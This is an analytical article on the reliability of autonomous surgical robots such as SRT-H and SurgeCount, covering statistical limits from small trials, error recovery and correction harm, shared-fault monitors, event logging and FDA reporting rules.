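Requiring approval for each step keeps the surgeon involved, but approving can become a habit. With three approvals per stitch, the operators in the 2023 cuff closures gave about 132 approvals, and one stitch needed adjusting. Someone who has pressed "approve" a hundred times without finding a problem may no longer be looking closely at the tissue. Surgeons would probably pay more attention if they had to approve only the irreversible steps, such as the two cuts in a gallbladder removal. They would still need regular practice at taking over, on a simulator or by doing some of the routine operations themselves.

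## What the trial results say about reliability

Nobody yet knows how often SRT-H fails, and therefore how often a supervisor would have to rescue it. Its lead developer, Ji Woong Kim, said in the Medscape article reproduced by Awesome Capital that the work shows AI models can be made "reliable enough for surgical autonomy". The evidence is eight successes in eight operations on pig gallbladders outside the body.

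### Eight successes in eight trials

Suppose that the robot fails in a share *p* of operations like those in the trial, and that one outcome does not affect the next. The chance of eight successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁸. A robot that fails 10% of the time would manage this in about 43% of such trials, and one that fails 20% of the time in about 17%. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we can look for the *p* at which eight straight successes would be a 1-in-20 event:

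(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

SRT-H completed eight operations without a failure, so with 95% confidence, its true failure rate is below about 31%. This means that if many laboratories ran trials and calculated their limits this way, at least 95% of the limits would be above the true rate. The limit is one-sided because a trial without failures cannot rule out a failure rate of zero. The true rate may well be much lower than 31%, but eight operations are too few to show that.

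For *n* operations without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Operations, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Krieger told Science Friday that the eight operations were consecutive. This matters because even a mediocre robot could have a perfect record if its team reported only its eight best runs.

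The limit applies only to operations like those eight, with the same robot, the same kind of prepared organ and the same trained network. Retraining a network can change its error rates even when the design and data stay the same. When Huang and colleagues trained FoMo-FD from four different random starting points, its false alarm rate with the wrist camera averaged 4.7%, compared with 2.5% for the main version. An improved SRT-H would therefore need a new trial, although the old results would still be some guide.

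### Forty-eight corrections

SRT-H also made about 48 corrections, and no operation failed. If we count these as 48 independent successes, the same formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06,

so fewer than about 6% of corrections would fail. This looks much better than 31%, but it adds nothing to what we know about whole operations. If each of six corrections has a 6% chance of failing, all six succeed about 69% of the time, which brings the failure rate back to 31%.

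The 48 corrections are also not independent. Six corrections on one gallbladder share the same tissue, lighting and camera position, so a duct that is easy to see makes all six easier, and a difficult organ could make several fail together.

*EndoRSI* (2026) tested policies that steer a robotic endoscope, using pig windpipes outside the body. In each of two rounds of tests, every policy made 21 attempts, seven in each of three windpipes. The study counts only the three windpipes as independent and treats the repeated attempts as technical repetitions.

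Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped data like this. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how similar the observations within a group are, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ at 0.2, an invented value, 48 corrections in groups of six are worth 24, and the limit rises from 6% to about 12%. If all the corrections within an operation always succeeded or failed together, ρ would be 1 and they would be worth only eight.

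The number of corrections is also uncertain. It comes from a reported average of six corrections per operation, and an error that took three corrective instructions to fix might count as one correction or three.

### How recovery compounds

A high recovery rate can still leave many operations needing help, because the robot has to recover from every serious error. If it recovers from each of six errors with probability *r*, the probability that it completes the operation without help is *r*⁶. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the operation needs help if the robot fails to recover from any one of them.

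| Recovery from each error | Clean operations, 6 errors each | Clean operations, 12 errors each | Chance of eight clean operations in a row, 6 errors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 9% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 62% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 95% |

A robot that recovers from 95% of its errors would need rescuing in about one operation in four, yet it would match SRT-H's perfect record in about one in twelve repeats of the trial. A robot that recovers from 99% would match that record in more than half of the repeats, but would still fail in about 6% of operations. The trial results can't distinguish these two robots with any confidence, although the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital.

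Difficult operations matter so much because they can involve more errors. As the third column shows, doubling the number of errors at 95% recovery cuts the share of clean operations from 74% to 54%, even if each error is no harder to fix.

So far this assumes that the robot notices every error. If it detects only a share *d* of them, and *r* applies only to those, an operation that produces *E* errors on average is left with

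*E*(1 − *dr*).

For example, if a robot makes six errors per operation, detects 95% of them and recovers from 95% of those it detects, it would fix about 90% of its errors (0.95 × 0.95). That would leave an average of about 0.6 uncorrected errors per operation (6 × 0.0975). About 54% of operations would have no uncorrected errors, but some would have two or more.

These values are probably too pessimistic for SRT-H on its prepared organs. A robot with a 54% chance of a clean operation would have less than a 1% chance of eight clean operations in a row. Either SRT-H detected and fixed more than 90% of its errors, or some of the errors it left uncorrected did not matter.

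By the same formula, perfect recovery with 95% detection would still leave 0.3 errors per operation, and so would perfect detection with 95% recovery. Halving the number of errors the robot makes would have about the same effect, without any extra movements near the tissue.

### When the correction does harm

Each correction is itself a movement near tissue, so it may cause an injury that the original error would not have caused. Let *h* be the chance that a correction does harm, and *F* the number of needless corrections per operation, which the robot makes after false alarms. The expected number of problems left is then

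*E*(1 − *dr*) + *h*(*Ed* + *F*).

If the robot makes the same six errors and three needless corrections, and each correction has a 1% chance of causing harm, the extra term is 0.01 × (5.7 + 3), or about 0.09. The total rises from about 0.59 to 0.67, still far below the six errors that would remain without self-correction.

But a torn duct is not equivalent to a missed grasp. Suppose that an injury caused by a correction is 50 times as bad as the average error. Self-correction prevents about 5.4 errors per operation in this example, at the price of 8.7 corrections. It reduces the total harm only if

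50 × *h* × 8.7 < 5.4,

which means that fewer than about one correction in 80 may injure the patient. The factor of 50 is invented, but some such weighting is unavoidable, and a robot that mostly corrects trivial errors has a stricter limit to meet. Counts of completed tasks give no estimate of *h*, because a clip can end up in the right place after two retries that bruised the tube.

### The surgeons' record

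Human surgeons also make errors, so a robot does not need to be perfect to be useful. The injury that gallbladder surgeons fear most is damage to the main bile duct. Stanley Kalata and colleagues studied about a million older Americans who had their gallbladders removed (*JAMA Surgery*, 2023). Within a year, about 0.2% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery needed an operation to reconstruct the bile duct, compared with 0.7% of those whose surgeon used a robot. Surgeons steered those robots, so the difference is not evidence about autonomy. It may also partly reflect differences between the patients and surgeons in the two groups.

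To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous robot injures the duct in no more than 0.2% of operations, a team would need *n* operations without an injury, where

0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,497.

That is nearly 190 times as many operations as SRT-H has done. Matching the 0.7% rate would take 427 operations. If a single injury occurred in the series, matching the 0.2% rate would take about 2,370.

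Even 1,497 operations is optimistic, because a robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would have only a 5% chance of completing that many without an injury. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true injury rate of about one in 6,700, roughly one-thirteenth of the surgeons' rate. A trial could set a looser standard, such as showing that the robot's injury rate is less than twice the surgeons' rate. A robot that truly matched the surgeons' 0.2% rate would need about 5,000 operations for an 80% chance of meeting that standard, and could cause up to 12 injuries and still pass.

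The 0.2% rate also covers more work than SRT-H did. It applies to the entire operation, including the dissection in which the surgeon identifies the tubes, and to patients whose gallbladders were inflamed or scarred. SRT-H started after a person had done the dissection. If surgeons' injury rate is below 0.2% when they only clip and cut well-exposed tubes, the robot would need to complete even more operations to show that it matches them.

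Trials of this size are hard to run in a laboratory. Zbinden and colleagues write that researchers have to calibrate the robot and cameras for each task, reset the scene by hand after every attempt, and usually run attempts one at a time because they have few robots. Work on tissue or animals may also need ethics committee approval. A team that operated on two gallbladders every working day would need about three years to reach 1,497.

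Simulation could supply enough trials, but it is not yet accurate enough. Even the better version of the suturing simulator that Zbinden and colleagues built overstated real success rates by an average of 14 percentage points, 70 times the injury rate in question. Simulation is more useful for finding types of failure than for estimating how often a rare one happens.

A policy's accuracy on recorded data is an even worse substitute. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, which reports the rabbit appendix removals, compared versions of its policy that differed in how much of the vision network had been retrained. With more retraining, the average error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But in simulated operations, where the policy's own movements affected what happened next, the share of runs in which an instrument strayed more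 than 10 mm from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Each version made only 16 runs, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

### Time available and time needed

The formula for errors left accounts for whether an error is detected, but not when. An alarm after the blades have met cannot prevent the cut. A correction can prevent an irreversible error only if detecting the error and stopping the instrument together take less time than remains before the damage.

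| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| STAR's needle stroke | 0.5 s |
| Scissors closing (assumed) | 0.5 s |
| Electrosurgical cut in the live rabbits | 3.0–4.6 s |
| SRT-H's low-level policy replans while cutting | about every 0.7 s |
| FoMo-FD raises an alarm, average delay | 0.98 s |
| SRT-H's high-level policy makes its next decision | 1.5 s on average, 3 s at most |

FoMo-FD's delay varied with the type of failure. On the real robot, the average ranged from 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost the tissue to 1.70 seconds when the camera image froze. The longest average was 3.44 seconds, when the needle started in an unfamiliar place, but this was in a simulator that ran at about a fifth of normal speed.

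Once SRT-H's scissors start to close, the robot has very little chance to stop them. The blades could begin and finish closing within a single 0.7-second plan, and there is only a one-in-six chance that a high-level decision falls within any given half-second. Even if one did, the robot would need time to process the images and stop the blades.

The robot has more time to detect an error while the scissors approach the tube. The ordinary demonstrations that Hansen and colleagues recorded last four seconds on average across all tasks. If a cut takes about as long and the blades close in the last half-second, the approach takes 3.5 seconds and includes at least one high-level decision. But that decision may come while the scissors are still far from either tube. If it only becomes clear in the last second before closing that the scissors are around the wrong tube, the chance of a decision in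 that second is one in three. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports 95% accuracy for the correction flag, so the robot would detect this error about 32% of the time.

Holding the blades open until the next decision would remove this timing problem and, with two cuts per gallbladder, add at most six seconds to the operation. It would not help if the policy misidentified the tube, because another image from the same angle might lead to the same mistake.

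The rabbit system has a check of this kind. Its cutting instrument burns through tissue with an electric current, which the program switches on only if five conditions hold: the policy's signal passes a threshold, the policy requests the current twice in a row, the jaws are closed, the system is armed, and an operator's safety control permits it. In the three completed operations, the jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples of cutting. These conditions keep the current off while the jaws are open, but they do not test whether the closed jaws are holding the right tissue, or any tissue.

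A cut that takes three seconds or more also gives a monitor time to interrupt it. An alarm after one second could stop the current before the instrument cut all the way through the tissue. The tissue would still be burned, but a surgeon might have less to repair than after a complete cut.

### From the bench to a living body

Daniel Herron, the outside surgeon quoted in the Medscape article, called SRT-H's trial an early step and very different from a full gallbladder removal. Besides the bleeding, heartbeat and smoke that a bench test lacks, he pointed to the diaphragm, which pushes the gallbladder back and forth with each breath. Kim replied, in effect, that the robot had coped with organs of different shapes. That is a fair point against the idea that SRT-H had memorised one organ, but all the tissue had two clearly separated tubes.

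Operating on living tissue could worsen every term in the formula for errors left. Tissue movement would cause more errors, blood and smoke would hide some of them from the cameras, and torn or swollen tissue would make recovery harder. If the errors doubled to 12 and the detection and recovery rates both fell from 95% to 90%, the robot would leave about 2.3 errors per operation, nearly four times as many as before. A doubling is plausible because STAR needed twice as many adjustments per stitch in living pigs as on phantoms.

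SRT-H's timing would make breathing motion especially hard to handle. At 14 breaths a minute, each breath takes about 4.3 seconds, so 70% of a breath would pass between two high-level decisions. If the tissue moved 10 mm out and 10 mm back with each breath, it would shift by about 3 mm on average during the 0.7 seconds that the low-level policy follows one plan. That could be enough to miss a narrow tube. Training on moving tissue might teach the policy to anticipate this motion, but its demonstrations were performed on organs held still by a rack and a third robot arm.

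Unusual anatomy is a separate problem, because the trial gives no information about it at all. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs from the training set for this reason. If the same share of future cases were abnormal and the robot failed in every one, its overall failure rate would be at least 10%, however well it did on the rest. Combining this worst case with the 31% limit for normal organs gives

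0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 38%.

The share may differ in people. Krieger described the pigs as healthy, but surgeons often remove people's gallbladders because of stones and inflammation. These can scar the tissue and stick the duct and artery together. A surgeon who cannot separate them may decide not to cut either, and SRT-H's training included no examples of that decision.

In a passage quoted by ZME Science, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that moving from organs on a bench to living bodies "brings several challenges" and requires further studies. Nuha Yassin, the robotic surgery lead at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, called for careful work on how to carry the findings safely into a human pilot. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, found the results impressive but thought clinical use was still years away. Krieger told Science Friday in July 2025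 that his team would test the robot in living pigs before designing a first study in people. Such early studies are usually small, and thirty patients without a failure would only lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 10%, so they would mainly be useful for revealing new kinds of error.

In the rabbit operations, the learned policy completed the appendix removal in three of four animals, and all four survived the following week of observation. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm at handover before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. One failure in four is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 75%. Excluding the fourth animal, because the policy never acted, lowers that limit only to 63%.

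Training the rabbit policy first on recordings from rabbit cadavers reduced its prediction error when the team then used only a quarter of the recordings from live rabbits, but made almost no difference when they used all of them. The team concluded that a policy for living tissue has to be trained on data from living tissue.

The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the policy which stage of the operation it was in. A separate network was supposed to judge this from the endoscope's images, but in the live animals it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The team blames the change in the endoscope's images between training and use. SRT-H's high-level policy uses the same kind of image to choose the next task and to decide when a correction is necessary, so its 95% accuracy on organs outside the body may not hold in live animals. The 24.6% figure can't be applied directly to SRT-H,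 because judging the stage of an operation is a different task from detecting an error.

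## How self-correction can hide risk

Every learned policy makes mistakes, and a robot that cannot recover from them would have to perform a long procedure almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that designers should build robots that handle small mistakes well, instead of trying to eliminate every error. Surgeons also correct small mistakes as they work, and those who sewed phantom bowel for comparison with STAR often pulled the needle out and tried again.

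Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from a task that involves no tissue. Surgical teams count sponges before closing a wound, because a sponge left inside can seriously harm the patient. In *SurgeCount*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tabletop robot that takes three sponges from a tangled pile, one at a time, and puts each into the next slot of a tray. A trained policy performs short skills, such as gripping the blue thread attached to a sponge. After each skill the arms stop, and a vision-language model compares the camera images with a written protocol and chooses the next skill. If the gripper has missed, the robot tries again.

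The robot often missed, gripping a visible thread in 37 of 69 attempts and a thread that the other arm first had to uncover in 17 of 52. It still completed 12 of 20 counts, compared with 3 of 20 for the best of four policies that Kim, Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data and ran without the checks. The checks may not explain all of the difference, since SurgeCount also runs each skill to its end, while one of the other policies kept switching between skills.

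The argument is weakest in calling such mistakes "small". When SRT-H's clip applier reached for both tubes at once, the mistake was small only because the robot corrected it before the jaws closed.

### What a success rate leaves out

An operation with six corrected errors counts the same in a success rate as one with none. SurgeCount's 20 trials included about 86 retries, which the success rate of 12 of 20 doesn't show. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* describes SRT-H as "self-correcting when things don't go as expected", which makes the corrections sound like a strength but doesn't show how often the robot needed them. Kim and colleagues do report the number of corrections alongside the success rate and duration.

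Corrections are worth reporting because they happen often enough to measure. SRT-H succeeded in all eight operations, but its failure rate could still be anywhere between zero and 31%. It made 48 corrections in those operations, which puts the average between about 4.4 and 8 per operation, with 95% confidence, if corrections occur independently and at a steady rate. If a hospital changed its endoscope and the average doubled to 12, another eight operations would include about 96 corrections. That increase would be a clear warning even if all eight operations succeeded.

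People can also get used to errors that cause no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but those flights returned safely, and engineers came to accept the damage as normal. A surgical team might likewise come to accept a robot approaching the wrong tube after watching it back away 50 times.

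Publishing corrections with the results would help, but a count alone could mislead. A cautious robot may correct itself more often than a less cautious one, and a developer could lower the count by making the robot less sensitive to errors. A useful report would give the type of each error, the number of attempts needed to fix it, and how close the robot came to an irreversible action. These details would distinguish a missed grasp in open space from a *near miss*, an error that would have injured the patient if nothing had interrupted it.

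### Damage from repeated attempts

SurgeCount's retries did not harm the sponges, but tissue is easier to damage. In *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery* (2018), Barrie, Russell and colleagues fitted a force sensor to a keyhole grasper and squeezed the colon of a living, anaesthetised pig. They applied five forces between 10 and 70 newtons, each for 5, 30 and 60 seconds, then compared the muscle in grasped and ungrasped areas under a microscope.

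Both layers of muscle had changed significantly after grasps of 50 newtons or more, even when the grasp lasted five seconds. At lower forces, the results depended partly on time. Barrie and colleagues multiplied force by time to estimate the total load on the tissue, and all but one of the significant changes occurred above 300 newton-seconds. The exception was a grasp of 10 newtons for five seconds, at 56 newton-seconds.

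These thresholds are rough because they come from one pig and a hand-operated grasper. The 30-second grasp at a nominal 20 newtons peaked at 46 newtons, so the damage it caused is weak evidence of what a steady 20-newton grip would do.

Barrie and colleagues tested single grasps, while a robot's retries would squeeze the tissue repeatedly. If the load added up, three five-second grasps at 20 newtons in the same place would reach 300 newton-seconds. But tissue may recover between grasps, and a retry may grip a different spot. The effect of grasp duration is also disputed. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?*, a study of a surgical robot in pigs, cites an earlier experiment that found no link between the duration of a grasp and the damage. It also cites evidence that pulling tissue at a sharp angle raises the pressure at the grasper's tip, so a retry from an awkward position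 could do more harm than the first attempt.

For now, a limit on force has better support than a limit on total load. To enforce it, a robot has to measure or reliably estimate the force at the tip, which STAR could not do. SRT-H's policy works from camera images, which don't always show tissue damage.

A robot also needs a limit on retries, but a policy without memory may be unable to count them. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a policy that steers a surgical camera using only the current image. The policy levelled the horizon in only half of its attempts, and it can repeat corrections because it keeps no record of previous attempts.

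A separate program can count the robot's failed attempts. After several failed grasps in a row, SurgeCount switches to a different method, in which the left arm lifts the pile to expose the thread. If a skill stalls for a minute, the program starts a recovery or ends the trial. In surgery, the sensible last resort would be to hand over to the surgeon before retries damage the tissue the surgeon has to work with.

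### Faults that affect both the policy and its monitor

A monitor adds little protection against a fault that also affects it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, FoMo-FD and the policies it monitors use the same vision network, DINOv2. If that network gives nearly the same numbers for a duct and an artery, the policy may choose the wrong tube, and the monitor cannot detect the mistake.

Suppose that the policy makes an error in a share *e* of actions and that the monitor misses a share *m* of those errors. In a further share *s* of actions, a fault misleads both. The share of actions that end in an undetected error is

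*s* + (1 − *s*)*em*.

If *e* and *m* are both 5% and there are no shared faults, one action in 400 ends in an undetected error. If shared faults affect 1% of actions, the rate rises to about one in 80. Even if the monitor caught every other error, the rate would still be one in 100.

Huang and colleagues tested one such fault by freezing the camera image while the robot inserted a shunt. The table shows how many of the ten frozen-camera runs set off an alarm from each monitor.

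| Monitor | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 10 | 9 |
| FoMo-FD without the robot's commands | 2 | 2 |
| logpZO, which scores the current scene | 0 | 1 |
| RND, which scores the current scene | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement between three copies of the policy | 0 (both cameras together) | – |

A frozen image looks normal, so monitors that score single scenes mostly missed it. The copies of the policy all received the same frozen image, and their disagreement never raised an alarm. FoMo-FD did well because it also received the commands, and a scene that stays still while the robot is supposed to be moving is abnormal. A monitor that shares a vision network can therefore still be useful if it has another source of information.

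FoMo-FD also caught every case in which blood covered the view, from either camera. However, the blood was only droplets and blur that software added to the images, while real blood also flows, clots and hides the tissue underneath.

The wrist-camera monitor missed 14 of 320 failures, and adding a fixed camera caught only two more. The fixed camera detected 46% of failures overall, so it should have caught six or seven of the 14 if its misses had been unrelated to those of the wrist camera. In seven of the 14, the robot had failed to line up the ring with the post, an error that the fixed camera never detected. Combining the wrist-camera monitor with logpZO, which scores the images differently, caught five more failures than the wrist-camera monitor alone, but added one false alarm in 80 successful runs.

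A monitor with a different type of sensor would be even more independent. A force sensor still works when a film of blood blocks the camera's view, and joint sensors show whether an instrument has moved when the camera image is frozen. Surgeons can distinguish the tubes by injecting a dye that the liver passes into the bile, which makes the bile ducts glow in near-infrared light. Simple faults may not need a learned monitor. Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a frozen camera.

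### Mistaken recoveries

A robot may also continue because its software has wrongly judged a correction successful. SurgeCount's vision-language model misjudged a completed skill in 8 of 481 cases, or 1.7%. With a shorter prompt that left out the detailed rules for checking and recovery, the rate was 10.6%. Each trial includes roughly 24 checks, so at the 1.7% rate, about a third of trials would include at least one mistake if the mistakes were independent. The rate does not measure how serious the mistakes were. Mistaking a finished step for an unfinished one causes a needless retry, while the opposite mistake can let the robot continue with an empty gripper.

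A movement can also succeed and still give the wrong result. Kim, Zhang and colleagues report that the robot's placing skill worked in all 50 attempts, but only 47 slots were filled correctly. Their scoring rejects a slot that holds two sponges or was filled out of order, which may explain the other three. SurgeCount tracks filled slots only through its own visual checks. In a hospital, a false record of a full slot could keep the team from noticing that a sponge is missing.

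An alarm that stops is also poor evidence of recovery. FoMo-FD compares each new scene with the preceding ones, and Huang and colleagues warn that its score may weaken once those earlier scenes are abnormal too. On their real robot, the earlier scenes cover only about 0.4 seconds. If a needle slips and stays crooked, the alarm may sound at first, but the score can fall once the earlier scenes also show the crooked needle. The alarm should therefore stay on until a separate check confirms that the needle is straight.

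Some programs cannot reverse a wrong judgement. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes a stage-tracking network, whose job the surgeon had to take over in the live rabbits. Because the stages have a fixed order, the program only let the network's estimate move forward. This stops the estimate from switching back and forth between stages, but if it moved on before the grasper was holding the appendix, it could not return to the grasping stage.

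The best time to catch a mistaken recovery is just before an irreversible action. Zbinden and colleagues' criteria for judging SRT-H's clips and cuts could be a starting point. The first clip succeeds only if it stays on the tube after the applier opens. For a cut, the scissors must go between the second and third clips, then draw the duct a few millimetres away before closing. People applied these criteria to completed attempts, but a robot could check the clips and the position of its blades before each cut.

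The criteria assume that the left tube is the cystic duct without establishing that it is. If it were the main bile duct, a neatly placed cut could meet every criterion and still cause the injury that surgeons fear most.

In an invented example, 90% of corrections succeed, and a check passes 98% of the successful corrections and 10% of the failed ones. About 1.1% of the corrections that pass have actually failed. A second, independent check of the same quality would reduce this to about 0.12%, but repeating the first check on the same image would not reduce it at all.

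SurgeCount waited almost nine seconds on average for the answer to each check, or about three and a half minutes per trial. Kim, Zhang and colleagues accept this delay because teams count sponges at the end of an operation, when little is urgent. Nine seconds would be too long during a bleed, but checking both cuts in a gallbladder removal would add only about 18 seconds. SurgeCount also treats any unreadable answer as a failed check, which would be a sensible rule for a robot using scissors too.

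### What logs and official reports would contain

SurgeCount logs every decision with a one-sentence reason, so an investigator can trace each recovery. A surgical robot could log its corrections in the same way, along with the forces and images that preceded them. The result would still need to be measured independently, because if the robot wrongly classifies an error as corrected, its log will probably record a success.

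Few of these entries would reach a regulator. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a medical device report to the FDA covers a death or injury to which the device may have contributed, or a malfunction that could lead to one if it happened again, even if it harmed nobody the first time. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a malfunction. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

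US regulations define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the manufacturer presents self-correction as part of the design, a robot that misses a tube and tries again is arguably performing as intended, so the error may not count as a malfunction. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to a robot on the market.

| Event | Would the manufacturer have to report it? |
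|---|---|
| The robot misses a tube, then clips it correctly | Probably not |
| The robot retries five times and bruises the tissue, but the patient needs no treatment | Probably not, unless the retries count as a malfunction that could cause serious harm next time |
| The robot freezes while holding a vessel, and a restart fixes it | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm |
| The robot cuts the main bile duct | Yes |

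A manufacturer could make the second case clearer by specifying, for example, that the robot never makes more than three attempts to place a clip. A fourth attempt would then be a malfunction, and the manufacturer would have to assess whether it was reportable.

Existing reports, mostly about robots that surgeons steer, give some idea of how well this system works. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States. Malfunctions made up 75.9% of the reports, injuries 13.1% and deaths 1.4%. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%. In about one report in ten, the team had to restart the robot, switch to another technique or postpone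 the operation.

Alemzadeh and colleagues also found 160 reports that described an injury to the patient but were filed as "malfunction" or "other". Anyone who counted injuries only by the official categories would have missed them.

Many malfunctions are probably never reported to the FDA. It received about one malfunction report for every 200 operations, while studies at individual hospitals found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average. The hospital figure includes faults found before surgery, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain without under-reporting. The number of reports per operation also rose sharply by 2013, although reported injuries and deaths had stayed fairly level since 2007. The rise could mean more faults or more diligent reporting.

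Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024), in *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, reviewed 544 consecutive chest operations at one Japanese hospital and found problems with the robotic system in 15 (2.8%). In two cases, the instruments moved unevenly until the surgeons restarted the robot, and nobody found the cause. A log that recorded only "fault resolved" would hide the risk that the same fault could return.

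In another case, a robotic stapler stopped partway through cutting the artery to the lung because loose staples had jammed its blade. The robot detected the problem itself, and the team finished the cut with an ordinary stapler, without bleeding. Ogihara and colleagues classified the stop as a human factor, because the robot was working as designed and the surgeons had chosen staples of the wrong size. The classification is reasonable, but it shows how easily a count of robot faults can omit a dangerous event when the robot's own safeguard works.

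Newer studies offer only a partial update. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on hip robots from 2017 to 2021, of which 55.7% were hardware failures during surgery. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, and 46% involved patient harm. This set is smaller than the number of reports Alemzadeh and colleagues counted for 2013 alone, so it must be a selection, and the 46% doesn't show that the robot became more dangerous. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from 2026, still calls the analysis of 2000–2013 the most comprehensive.

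IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires a device to remain safe when any single fault occurs, and IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots. By the single-fault principle, if the failure of a camera or vision network disables both the policy and its monitor, that failure counts as a single fault, so the manufacturer would need another safeguard that still works.

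A third standard, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to assess risks and to keep collecting safety information once a device is in use, which is a good reason to log corrections. Under the standard, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that wanted to allow three retries on a bile duct would have to justify that number itself, with more evidence than measurements of single grasps on one pig's colon.
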